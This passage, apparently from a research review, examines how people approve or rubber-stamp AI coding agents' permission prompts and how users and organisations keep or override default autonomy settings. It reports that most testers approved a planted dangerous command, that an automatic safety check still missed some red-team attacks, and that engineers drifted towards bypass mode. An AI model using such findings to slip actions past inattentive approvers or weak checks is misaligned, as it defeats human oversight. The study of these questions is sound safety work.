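Private data is the clearest case. Both actions in this category overreached, so a "never" rule would have blocked them without blocking any acceptable ones. Only 10 of the 35 participants chose "never", while 23 chose "ask". Of those 23, 17 then let the assistant read their private messages. Choosing "ask" was reasonable, since participants didn't know what the assistant would propose, but it protected them only if they were willing to refuse.

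Several obvious explanations for the higher approval rate don't fit the data well:

- **Fatigue.** People with rules saw fewer prompts than people who decided on every action.
- **Haste.** They spent about 9 seconds on each prompt, compared with about 8 in the other group. The other group's average includes some trivial requests, but there is no sign that people with rules rushed.
- **Selection.** People who chose "never" got no prompts for that kind of action, so those who did get prompts may have been more permissive from the start. But even counting every overreaching action, with or without a prompt, 60% went ahead in the rules group and 40% in the other.

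People who had written rules may have felt they had already dealt with the dangers, and so treated each prompt as a formality. This is a guess, because Yan didn't collect participants' reasons. The people with rules stopped less, but participants in every group reported high control, and the ratings didn't differ reliably between groups.

Yan defined overreach by the assigned tasks, not by what each participant wanted, so some of the approvals weren't mistakes. In the rules group, all 31 people who got a prompt about phoning the airport to confirm the flight approved the call, as did 88% of those who decided on every action. The study also didn't put anyone's real money or messages at risk. The difference between the groups is therefore more informative than either approval rate alone.

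### One dangerous command in a coding session

In Anthropic's study of 1,053 paid testers, one approval prompt partway through each tester's coding session showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, whereas Anthropic's automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands. Approving the command did no damage, because only the text of the prompt had changed.

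About 17% of testers refused when the command came early in the session, but only about 5% did after 50 or more prompts. This looks like habituation, which research on browser warnings also suggests. But the drop may also arise because people who click quickly get through more prompts, and Anthropic doesn't report whether the command's timing was randomized. Fatigue within the session can explain only a small part of the problem, since about 83% of testers approved the command even when it came early.

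The test environment probably made testers less careful than they would be at work, because it didn't contain their own code and they wouldn't have to repair any damage or explain it to colleagues. If they assumed that nothing in the environment mattered, approving the command was a sensible way to get on with the task. Knowing that someone was evaluating them could have made them more careful, but they didn't know which behaviour the vendor was recording, so they may have concentrated on the coding.

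Anthropic also had an interest in the result. It paid for the study and published it in the announcement that made auto mode the default, as evidence for the change. With more than 1,000 testers, the low refusal rate is unlikely to be due to chance. But to show how far it applies to people working on their own projects, another organisation would have to repeat the test with them.

Participants in Yan's study who decided on every action refused 60% of overreaching actions, more than four times the refusal rate of Anthropic's testers. Two differences between the studies could explain much of this gap. Yan described every action in plain language, such as reading recent bank transactions, while Anthropic's testers had to recognise danger in a command. Also, more than a third of the actions in Yan's simulation overreached, so participants regularly had reason to refuse, while Anthropic's testers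 faced a single planted command among their usual prompts. Neither study deliberately varied these features, but both suggest that an "ask" setting protects people better when its prompts are easy to understand and often worth refusing.

### What programmers say about their own approvals

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered questions about permission requests. In the survey, where people could choose more than one answer, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% that they skimmed them and 21% that they approved them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time.

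These figures probably overstate how carefully respondents read prompts. If half of Anthropic's testers had read every prompt carefully and recognised a clearly dangerous command, at least half would have refused it. The two studies involved different people, but the gap between 48% and 14% is large.

In the survey, 77% of practitioners said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. This would be an efficient way to handle 60 prompts a day, but it only works if people notice which prompts are risky before reading them properly.

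The interviews suggest several reasons why people stop reading:

- **Effort.** One practitioner who read and approved requests by hand called it exhausting. Another said that prompts defeated the purpose of a fast agent, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something".
- **Familiarity.** A third had worried about permissions at first, but stopped caring after many similar requests.
- **Deadlines.** A fourth described having three hours to deliver something and reading nothing at all.
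- **Other protection.** Some paid less attention when the agent was working inside a sandbox, which is a better reason than the others.

Salerno and colleagues therefore warn vendors not to treat repeated approvals as a sign of what users want. The same caution applies when people switch off "ask" altogether, because someone who changes to "auto" under deadline pressure may still want the agent to ask before it deletes anything.

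The survey also weakly supports the idea that fear of blame could keep people on "ask", since 31% said they were more careful with permissions at work than on personal projects. But people can read prompts more carefully without being more likely to keep the setting. Salerno and colleagues recruited people through their own contacts, Reddit and other social media, so practitioners with strong views about permissions may be overrepresented.

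### "Always Allow" as a way to dismiss prompts

A much smaller study found even less careful reading. For *Options, Not Clicks*, Li, Khabra and colleagues (2026) built a permission tool and recruited 16 people through university mailing lists and LinkedIn to test it. Before the test, 13 said they used "Always Allow" simply to get rid of prompts, and only three said they read prompts carefully. With so few people, the true share who use "Always Allow" this way could be anywhere from about 54% to 96%, even if the 16 were typical of AI users.

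Participants used the "Always Allow" button less in the laboratory than these answers suggest, choosing it in only 13% of decisions with ordinary prompts. They may have been more careful because researchers were watching, or the nine short tasks may have tired them less than a working day would.

The new tool let people limit a standing permission, for example to one folder, and they picked "Always Allow" in 46% of decisions. The usual version of the button apparently requires more trust than many people want to give. People who use it anyway to stop the prompts may end up permitting far more than they intended.

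Li and colleagues also examined 50 real sessions from six developers. By their definition, 291 of the 1,435 actions went beyond what the developer had approved earlier, and a standing permission for the whole tool would have allowed all 291. A vendor could therefore use narrower allow rules to reduce prompts while keeping more protection than whole-tool permissions do. Li and colleagues had an interest in finding this, since their own tool provides narrower rules.

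### Where people say they draw the line

For *You Shall Not Pass!* (2026), Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues asked 448 Microsoft developers to describe in their own words what they did and didn't want AI to handle. The researchers sorted 1,535 answers by the highest level of autonomy each one accepted. In 74%, the developer wanted to keep AI out, receive only suggestions, or approve the AI's work before it took effect. Another 10% let AI go ahead unless the developer stopped it, and 16% accepted full automation.

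Moving from required approval to an optional veto is similar to switching from "ask" to "auto". Developers with more AI experience were more willing to make that move. An increase of one standard deviation in experience was associated with 29% higher odds of being willing, which would raise a share of 26% to about 31%. This fits the rise in auto-approval among experienced Claude Code users. But Choudhuri and colleagues surveyed people only once, so they can't tell whether experience changes people's minds or whether people who like AI autonomy use AI more.

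Developers were less willing to give up required approval for tasks they enjoyed and saw as part of who they were, and more willing to give it up for mentally demanding tasks. Those who felt accountable for a task were less willing to let AI produce the work at all. But accountability had no clear effect on whether they would make approval optional, where an effect would be expected if fear of blame kept people on "ask".

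The 74% figure is probably a little high, because when an answer could fit two levels, the researchers counted it at the lower one. They also left out 412 people whose written answers had no useful content, so the results may represent developers with stronger opinions. Developers who wrote that AI code needs approval also hadn't yet had to approve 60 actions in a day, and they might answer differently if they had.

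Outside software, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, gave 289 American adults with AI experience nine scenarios each, from booking travel to coping with emotional distress. When asked how much of the task they would want an AI system to do, people chose "the entire amount" in 15% of cases and "none" in 16%. They chose complete delegation most often for communication (25%) and least often for mental health (10%). People who trusted the AI more, or had already used it for the same task, wanted to delegate more.

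Wheeler and colleagues say people typically want bounded autonomy, in which AI does much of the work while people stay involved or keep the final decision. One participant wanted an agent to find appointment times but ask before confirming any. Yet participants explicitly asked for approval, review or another form of control in only 8.8% of the usable written answers.

That is far below the 81% of rules in Yan's study that told the assistant to ask. Wheeler and colleagues asked people how the AI should perform the task, so many may have wanted a final say without thinking to mention it. Still, people seem much more likely to want to approve actions when they see "ask" as a ready-made option, so the wish may be weaker than Yan's figure suggests.

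### Wanting to be asked

How much people want an agent to ask for approval depends on the action as well as the person. In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) had 20 computer science students use OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer, for five everyday tasks. The students most wanted the agent to ask first when it was emailing a professor, with an average rating of 4.65 on a scale from 1 to 5. They wanted this less strongly when it checked whether an assignment was ready to submit, even though the researchers rated the stakes of that task as higher. An email goes to someone else and can't be taken back, while a student can still check the chosen file before submitting it.

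Students also regretted delegating when the agent acted without showing them a preview, even if they rated the result as successful. The sample is tiny and the email account was a test account, but this regret suggests that people value being asked for its own sake, as well as for the chance to catch mistakes.

If so, a person can sincerely want approval prompts and still approve nearly all of them. The prompts give them a sense of being in charge, which Yan's participants reported whether or not they stopped many actions. Such people might keep "ask" longer than the switching rule predicts, because each prompt gives them that feeling as well as taking up their time. But they would get little of the protection that "ask" is meant to provide.

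Another possibility is that people want to review actions but can't keep doing it. The practitioners who complained of exhaustion and deadlines fit this explanation better. They should welcome fewer prompts as long as dangerous actions still trigger one, while people who mainly value being asked might object to losing even pointless prompts. Most of these studies recorded either what people wanted or what they did, so they can't show which group is larger. Yan recorded both, but only in a single simulated day that lasted about 11 minutes.

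People also tend to distrust auto modes when researchers ask about them. In the study by Li and colleagues, 14 of the 16 participants said they would use an auto mode only for low-stakes tasks. This was also a stated preference, and most of the participants admitted to dismissing prompts with "Always Allow".

### An open default and an unwanted prompt

In *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use*, Ma, Yang and colleagues (2026) used a language model to sort 73,093 Reddit posts from January to April 2026 by people who had used or tried to use OpenClaw. Only about 3% were mainly about approval and other points where a user can intervene. Many more were about costs, installation and how well the underlying model worked.

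One user complained in a post that OpenClaw's default configuration let anyone who found the computer's internet address reach the agent's administrative controls. The user listed four changes that owners needed to make themselves. This default concerned network access, not approval, but like "auto", it doesn't interrupt users or draw their attention to the risk. A single post can't show how many owners kept the default.

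Another user had the opposite complaint, that their computer kept requesting permission for things they had asked the agent to do. They wrote, "I feel like I haven't set things up correctly." A vendor may make "ask" the default as advice to watch the agent, but this user took the prompts as a sign that the settings were wrong. If many people react this way, the default's implied endorsement will do little to keep them on "ask".

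A third user kept only one checkpoint: the agent could not send anything without a human. This is much closer to the bounded autonomy people describe in surveys than a prompt for every step would be. The posts come from people who chose to write about OpenClaw on Reddit, some of them more than once, so they illustrate reactions but don't show how common those reactions are.

### The missing experiment

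No published experiment seems to have randomly assigned AI users to a default autonomy level and tracked whether they kept it. The closest is probably *Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents* (2025), which compared three versions of an agent that writes and sends messages. One needed approval for every message, one sent everything itself, and one held back messages that might contain sensitive information. Participants could only watch the version that sent everything itself, so their reactions don't show whether they would have kept that setting given the choice.

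Yan's simulation also doesn't compare defaults, because people had to choose their rules without a preset. Researchers could preselect "ask" for one random group and "go ahead" for another, require a third to choose, and let everyone change the setting at any time. The test would have to run for weeks with people's real accounts, because few people will tire of prompts in 11 minutes.

It would also need far more people. With 35 in each group, the margin of error on the invented company's 50-point default effect would be about 19 points either way, compared with about 5 points with 500 in each group.

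Towards the end, researchers could plant a request with no real consequences to see how many of the people who had kept "ask" were still reading the prompts.

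## When experts and organisations override defaults

Many users of coding agents are professional programmers, and in some companies an administrator chooses their default autonomy setting. Most of the evidence so far comes from savers, bereaved families and website visitors, who had little special knowledge of what they were choosing. If people keep defaults because they take them as recommendations, experts should keep them less often.

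### Economists who ignored the default

Löfgren, Martinsson and colleagues (2011), in *Are experienced people affected by a pre-set default option*, tested this with environmental economists, who know more about carbon offsets than almost anyone. In 2008, 240 of them registered online for a conference in Gothenburg and answered a question about paying to offset the emissions from their flight. The price was €10 from within Europe and €40 from elsewhere. The website randomly chose which answer, if any, each person saw already selected:

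| Preselected answer | Share who paid for the offset |
| :--- | :--- |
| Don't offset | 39.3% |
| Offset | 43.2% |
| None | 46.8% |

The default effect was 3.9 percentage points, which could easily be chance. Löfgren and colleagues concluded that defaults have less effect on experienced people.

The sample was too small to rule out an effect. With about 80 people in each group, the margin of error is about 15 points either way, so the true effect could be as large as 19 points. That is still below the 27-point average in the meta-analysis by Jachimowicz and colleagues, so the economists probably responded less to the default than most people in experiments.

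It is less clear that their expertise was the reason. No laypeople filled in the same form, so the economists can only be compared with people in other studies, who faced other choices. Environmental economists have also probably formed an opinion about offsets long before they book a flight. Their knowledge may have made them less susceptible to the default, but so may already having an opinion, which a layperson can have too.

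### Doctors and the order form

Doctors are experts too, but the defaults in their prescription and referral software strongly affect what patients get. In November 2014, the University of Pennsylvania's health system added a box labelled "dispense as written" to its prescription screen. Unless the doctor ticked it, the patient received the generic equivalent of any brand-name drug. The share of prescriptions for generics rose from 75% to more than 98%, according to Penn Medicine.

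*Generic medication prescription rates after health system-wide redesign of default options* (2016) notes that an earlier default had a much smaller effect. When internal medicine doctors searched for a brand-name drug, the software showed only the generics and put the brand names on another tab. This raised generic prescribing by 5.4 percentage points. Both defaults took about one click to override. The effects may have differed because doctors who searched for a familiar brand noticed it was missing and looked for it, whereas the unticked box changed the prescription without interrupting them.

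Doctors overrode the default when they had a reason. They ticked the opt-out box for about 2% of prescriptions for most drugs, but for 22% of prescriptions for Synthroid, a thyroid drug. Penn Medicine attributes the higher rate to a known difference in hormone levels between Synthroid and its generic version.

Randomised trials confirm that doctors respond to defaults. Researchers randomised the order in which five radiotherapy practices introduced a default of no daily scans for patients whose treatment was meant to relieve symptoms. Penn Medicine reported that the share of treatment courses with daily scans fell from 68% to 32%. National guidelines already recommended weekly scans for these patients, so the default reminded doctors of advice they had not been following. Doctors still overrode the default in about a third of cases.

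*Algorithm-Based Palliative Care in Patients With Cancer* (Parikh, Ferrell and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial at 15 cancer clinics in Tennessee. At seven of them, clinicians got a message whenever an algorithm flagged one of their patients for palliative care. Unless they opted out within 48 hours, a nurse phoned the patient to offer an appointment. Clinicians let the referral stand for 265 of 296 patients (89.5%), although opting out took only a reply with a reason. Within 12 weeks, 43.9% of the patients had seen a palliative care specialist, compared with 8.3% at the other clinics.

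The default does not account for all of that difference. To refer a patient, doctors at the other clinics had to identify the patient, raise the subject and place the order, while the algorithm and the nurse did most of this work at the seven clinics. Patients also had to agree to an appointment, and only 166 of the 265 did.

Defaults had much less influence on how many opioid tablets doctors prescribed. In *Effect of Changing Electronic Health Record Opioid Analgesic Dispense Quantity Defaults*, Bachhuber, Nash and colleagues (2021) randomised 36 clinics and emergency departments in New York, with 490 prescribers. Half of the sites got a default of 10 tablets, where previously there had usually been a default of 30 or none at all. The share of prescriptions for 10 tablets or fewer rose by 7.6 percentage points more at these sites than at the others, and the effect lasted for the 18 months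 of the trial. Prescribers at the sites with the new default still ordered more than 10 tablets in 46% of cases.

The trial also shows that a simple before-and-after comparison can overstate a default's effect. The share of small prescriptions rose by nearly 16 points at the sites with the new default, but it also rose about half as much at the sites without it. Some of the 23-point increase in generic prescribing in Pennsylvania could likewise have come from something other than the checkbox, though the increase is probably too large and too sudden to be mostly a trend. *Change in Default Prescription Length and Statin Prescribing Behavior* did use a comparison drug, and found that a new default raised the share of statin prescriptions written for 90 days by 20.3 points.

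### Expertise or a settled preference

Seniority doesn't seem to make doctors less influenced by defaults. Lord, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *Reduction in Opioid Prescribing After Removal of Electronic Health Record Defaults*, studied a Memphis hospital that removed a preset of 20 tablets for its most common opioid, so that prescribers had to enter a number. Senior emergency doctors then prescribed about 4.9 fewer tablets each time, and trainees about 5.1 fewer. Among surgeons, the senior doctors prescribed 5.3 fewer and the trainees hardly changed. If experience made doctors less influenced by the preset, the senior doctors should have changed least. However, the study had no comparison group, and growing concern about opioids at the time may also have reduced prescribing.

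Settled preferences explain these results better than expertise does. Most doctors probably have no strong feelings about brand names for blood pressure drugs, and they kept the default. Some had a view on Synthroid, and many had one on how many painkillers a particular patient needed, so they overrode those defaults more often. The economists had probably formed an opinion on offsets years earlier.

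The Synthroid comparison is the cleanest because the profession, the screen and the checkbox were the same. But doctors who preferred the brand also thought the wrong choice could harm a patient, so the effect of a strong preference is hard to separate from the effect of high stakes.

If this explanation is right, an experienced programmer won't necessarily be quick to change an agent's autonomy setting. Someone can know a lot about databases without having thought about which actions an agent should ask permission for. A programmer who has watched an agent delete a database probably has thought about it, and may override a default of "auto" within minutes.

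### Administrators with 412 settings

System administrators change settings as part of their job, so they are a better test of whether a professional will leave a default alone. Xu, Jin and colleagues (2015), in *Hey, You Have Given Me Too Many Knobs!*, obtained the configurations of many thousands of customers of a commercial storage system, covering everyone who used one version of it. They checked the results against smaller samples of people who ran the web server Apache or the database MySQL:

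| System | Number of settings | Settings that most users had changed | Settings that fewer than 1% had changed |
| :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Commercial storage system | 412 | 6.1% | 54.1% |
| MySQL | 221 | 10.0% | 49.8% |
| Apache | 90 | 16.7% | 31.1% |

These are shares of settings, not of administrators, so they don't mean that 94% of administrators are passive. More than 90% of the storage customers had changed each of ten settings, often because the software's developers couldn't know the right value in advance. An administrator who changes 20 settings out of 412 leaves 95% of them alone, but may have changed every setting that needed it.

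Administrators also keep defaults that don't suit their systems. Xu and colleagues examined 207 configuration errors that storage customers had reported, and in 94 (45.4%) the customer had kept an unsuitable default. Few of these defaults were settings that hardly anybody changes. In a case involving another system, Hadoop, the default stored data in a temporary folder, and a dozen machines lost their data when they restarted. The 45% applies only to reported errors, and customers probably solved many simpler problems without reporting them. Still, it is a reason not to assume that a professional who keeps a default has checked it.

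Administrators were more likely to change settings with visible effects, such as turning on backups, than settings that control the software's internal workings. If autonomy settings follow the same pattern, administrators should be more likely to change a default of "ask" than a default of "auto".

### Companies as customers

When Swiss energy suppliers made renewable power the standard option, about 80% of households and about 80% of businesses kept it, although businesses might be expected to watch their costs more closely. The green tariff was slightly more expensive, according to the University of Warwick. *Large and persistent effects of green energy defaults* (Liebe, Gewinner and Diekmann, 2021) studied more than 200,000 households and 8,000 businesses and found that the effect was largely stable for at least four years.

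The 80% is an upper limit on the default effect, since some businesses would have chosen green power anyway, perhaps because their customers like it. For many of the others, the extra cost was probably too small to be worth reviewing. Companies that spend heavily on electricity have more reason to look at their tariff, but a figure that counts every business equally would not show whether they behaved differently. Still, being an organisation did not by itself make customers more likely to override the default.

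Companies also face legal defaults, which are rules that apply unless a company chooses otherwise. In their review of earlier work, Löfgren and colleagues cite Listokin's 2009 study, *What do corporate default rules and menus do?*, as evidence that defaults matter in corporate law. Companies usually take legal advice on such choices, so ignorance of the alternatives probably does not explain the effect.

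### What an administrator can fix

Administrators can use Claude Code's managed settings to set everyone's default starting mode with `defaultMode` and to remove auto mode with `disableAutoMode`. If auto mode is removed, employees who are tired of prompts may turn to broad allow rules, or to bypass mode if the company hasn't blocked it.

Administrators can also narrow auto mode without removing it, by adding rules for actions that the automatic check must never approve, even if an employee asks for them. According to Anthropic, an employee who wants to take such an action has to leave auto mode or run the command by hand.

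In August 2026, Anthropic delayed the new default for Enterprise customers, partly to give administrators time to review the change. It also had to coordinate with the cloud companies that resell its models, and it planned to keep charging Enterprise customers for the automatic check until their default changed too. Anthropic doesn't explain why Enterprise administrators needed more time than those on the smaller Team plan. A likely reason is that large companies have security rules and audits that assume a person approves certain actions.

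Those administrators had some evidence to review, most of it from Anthropic. For example, Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, had attacked auto mode with deliberately harmful commands. The check missed 12% of these attacks at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. The attacks were artificial and much more malicious than ordinary work, so the miss rate in real use is probably different. Anthropic still recommends reviewing high-stakes changes to production systems by hand.

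Anthropic promised to notify Enterprise administrators before it changed their default in Claude Code, and in October it said it would email them before changing the default in its other apps. Such a notice makes inattention less likely because it reaches someone who can change the setting and whose job includes thinking about it. But if an administrator overlooks the email, the whole company gets the new default. Anthropic doesn't seem to have published how many administrators chose another mode.

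### Three companies that chose auto mode

On the day it announced the new default, Anthropic published accounts from companies that already used auto mode. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes three of them. A vendor chooses these customers because they are pleased with the product, so their accounts can show why a company might override a default but not how often companies do.

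Garner Health, an American health technology company, gave Claude Code to all 550 of its employees in February 2026. Its platform team had to maintain lists of approved commands by hand, and Claude Code often rejected commands that combined several steps. The company then used managed settings to make auto mode everyone's default. Evan Magnussen, who manages platform engineering there, says most colleagues now use it in every session. That suggests a high stay rate, but it is one manager's impression. Magnussen also says the company would have found the change dangerous without central records of what the agents do.

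At Gusto, which sells payroll and other software to small businesses, engineers were tired of approving commands, and some were moving towards skipping the checks altogether. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started in bypass mode that summer, so this was not unusual. Auto mode was therefore partly a way for Gusto to tighten control. The automatic check blocked something in about 10% of sessions from mid-May. Gusto takes this as evidence that the check is useful, but the figure doesn't show how many of the blocked actions were dangerous.

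Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, started building its own version of auto mode before Anthropic released one. Its engineers hated the approval prompts, but the company considered it too dangerous to let them turn the prompts off, for both security and legal reasons. Staff engineer Kai Zhou wrote a program that sent each proposed action to a small AI model, which approved the routine 90% and passed the rest to a person. Zhou dropped the project when auto mode came out.

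Employees at all three companies still want to decide some things themselves. Zhou switches back to approving by hand when Claude reviews a colleague's code, and Magnussen has told auto mode not to approve emails or chat messages. Chad Kunsman, a cloud engineer at Gusto, switches to accept edits mode and checks each action when working on live infrastructure. These people override their default for particular tasks and then go back to it. In a survey of which mode people use, all three would probably be counted as keeping auto mode.

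### Looser approvals, tighter limits

OpenAI's rules for its own staff combine a looser approval setting with limits that staff can't change. In *Running Codex safely at OpenAI*, published in May, OpenAI (2026) explained that it turns on auto-review. This overrode its own default, since auto-review was opt-in for customers at around that time.

OpenAI also requires its staff to keep Codex inside a sandbox, which rules out full access. Staff can't override that requirement. They may be able to change auto-review, since OpenAI lists it among the ordinary settings. Other rules let Codex reach approved websites, block certain others and require approval for unfamiliar ones. Common harmless commands run without approval.

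These rules suggest why an organisation might choose fewer prompts than an individual would, though OpenAI has an interest in presenting its product as safe. An organisation can run the agent in a sandbox and keep logs, so it depends less on each employee's attention. An individual can also turn on a sandbox, but has no security team to read the logs.

### A platform that kept "approve"

Some organisations override the vendor's default in the other direction. *Pegasus AI Studio* (Thareja, Rynge and colleagues, 2026) describes a web platform on which scientists use AI agents, including Claude Code and Codex, to build and run large computations on shared computers. The platform has three levels of autonomy: the agent only makes suggestions, acts with approval for riskier steps, or acts alone. It sets every agent to the middle level, although by then Claude Code was starting in auto mode by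 default for most customers.

The platform lets agents read anything and edit files in the user's project without asking, so users don't face a prompt at every step. An agent must ask before it writes elsewhere, because it could otherwise change its own permission settings. It must also ask before it submits a computation to the shared machines, even if the user has turned off the other confirmations. The developers haven't allowed any kind of action to run at the highest autonomy level, and say that more autonomy should follow evidence about which actions succeed without correction.

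Jobs on this platform run under the scientist's own name and can use up computing time that others need, so a mistake is more public than a broken file on a laptop. Thareja and colleagues don't report how many users turn off the optional confirmations. That number would show whether users keep a default with few, important prompts longer than one with many.

### Agent files in public projects

Company stories cover only organisations that made a deliberate choice. Madatha (2026), in *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents*, looked for traces of such choices in 10,008 public projects on GitHub. The study compared 6,145 files that instruct or configure AI agents with 24,436 files that run automated tasks such as testing new code:

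| | Agent files | Automated-workflow files |
| :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Saved at most twice | 74% | 24% |
| Declared what the tool may do | 0.5% | 33% |
| Typical age | 4 months | 17 months |
| Typical number of saved changes a month | 0.4 | 0.6 |

Most of these agent files have hardly changed, but they are also much younger than the workflow files. The gap narrowed considerably once the study allowed for age. Among files created since the start of 2024, agent files changed 0.4 times a month and workflow files 0.75 times.

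The 0.5% is probably not strong evidence that projects leave autonomy settings alone. Most agent files contain instructions in ordinary language, such as how to name variables, and nobody would expect to find permissions there, whereas workflow files have a standard place for them. Programmers can also set permissions in a personal file, and administrators in managed settings, neither of which normally appears in a public project. Madatha acknowledges that the study's program for detecting permissions was fragile, and it found only 31 genuine cases. Madatha was also promoting a tool for controlling such files, and so had an interest in finding them neglected.

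The workflow files may be the more informative half of the comparison, because their format is older and has a well-known place for permissions. Two-thirds of them still declared none. Programmers who know how to restrict an automated tool apparently often don't, though some may rely on a restriction set for the whole organisation.

### When organisations override

Five conditions might make people or organisations more likely to override a default: a settled preference, a visible cost that keeps recurring, liability for mistakes, staff whose job is configuration, and an easy central switch. The cases differ in which of these they had, as far as anyone can judge from outside:

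| Case | Settled preference | Visible recurring cost | Liability | Configuration staff and central switch | Share or direction of overrides |
| :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Economists and offsets | Probably | No | No | No | 39% or 57%, depending on the default |
| Doctors and most generics | Rarely | No | Yes | No | About 2% |
| Doctors and Synthroid | Sometimes | No | Yes | No | 22% |
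| Storage administrators | For some settings | For some settings | Probably | Yes | A small share of settings |
| Swiss businesses | Unknown | Small | No | Unknown | About 20% |
| Garner Health, Gusto, Nuro | Yes | Yes, prompts | Yes | Yes | Towards "auto" |
| PegasusAI Studio | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Towards "ask" |

Configuration staff and a central switch make defaults easy to override, but somebody must also have a reason to override them. The storage administrators had both the staff and the switch and still left most settings alone, including some that later caused failures.

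A settled preference is the best-supported reason for experts and organisations to override a default, mainly because of the Synthroid evidence. A visible, recurring burden also seems to matter, judging by what the three companies told Anthropic about prompts, but it has to be large enough to annoy somebody with the power to act. About four businesses in five kept paying the higher price of green electricity, even though it recurred with every bill.

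Liability doesn't consistently make people override defaults. Doctors are responsible for every prescription, but they may feel safer following a default their own hospital chose. In the AI cases, liability seems to have affected which setting an organisation chose more than whether it chose one. Liability kept Nuro from turning off the checks, and a similar concern led the developers of PegasusAI Studio to require approval for every submitted computation.

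The AI cases can't show which conditions are necessary, because they include only organisations that made a change. A proper test would also need companies that kept the vendor's default despite having annoyed engineers, a security team and a central switch. No independent survey seems to have measured how many companies set a mode for their staff or which mode they choose.

### One administrator, 550 employees

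Garner Health's administrators chose auto mode, which made it the default for 550 people. Employees may have more reason to keep their employer's default than a vendor's, because the employer knows the work and will find it hard to blame someone for following its own setting.

This makes usage figures easy to misread. Suppose 100 companies have 500 programmers each, and the vendor sets the default to "ask". If 20 administrators switch their companies to "auto", 10,000 programmers move off the default because of only 20 people's decisions. If one more administrator does the same, the share of programmers on "auto" rises by one percentage point. Researchers who treated the 50,000 programmers as independent would be far too confident in their results. The trials with doctors dealt with a similar problem by randomising whole clinics and accounting for similarities among patients at the same clinic.

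Large companies could further widen the gap between the number of decisions to change a default and the number of people affected. If large companies are more likely than small ones to have someone who manages these settings, a small share of companies could account for most of the employees who start in a mode other than the vendor's default.

A central choice also spreads mistakes and corrections equally fast. If Garner Health's setting were too loose for its finance staff, they would all have it until somebody noticed, and then one administrator could fix it for all of them.

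Choices can also spread between companies, because programmers copy each other's files. In Madatha's sample, about 10% of the agent and workflow files were exact copies of files in unrelated projects, and in most matching pairs the two files belonged to different organisations. A copied file can include a starting mode, such as accept edits, that its new owner has never considered.
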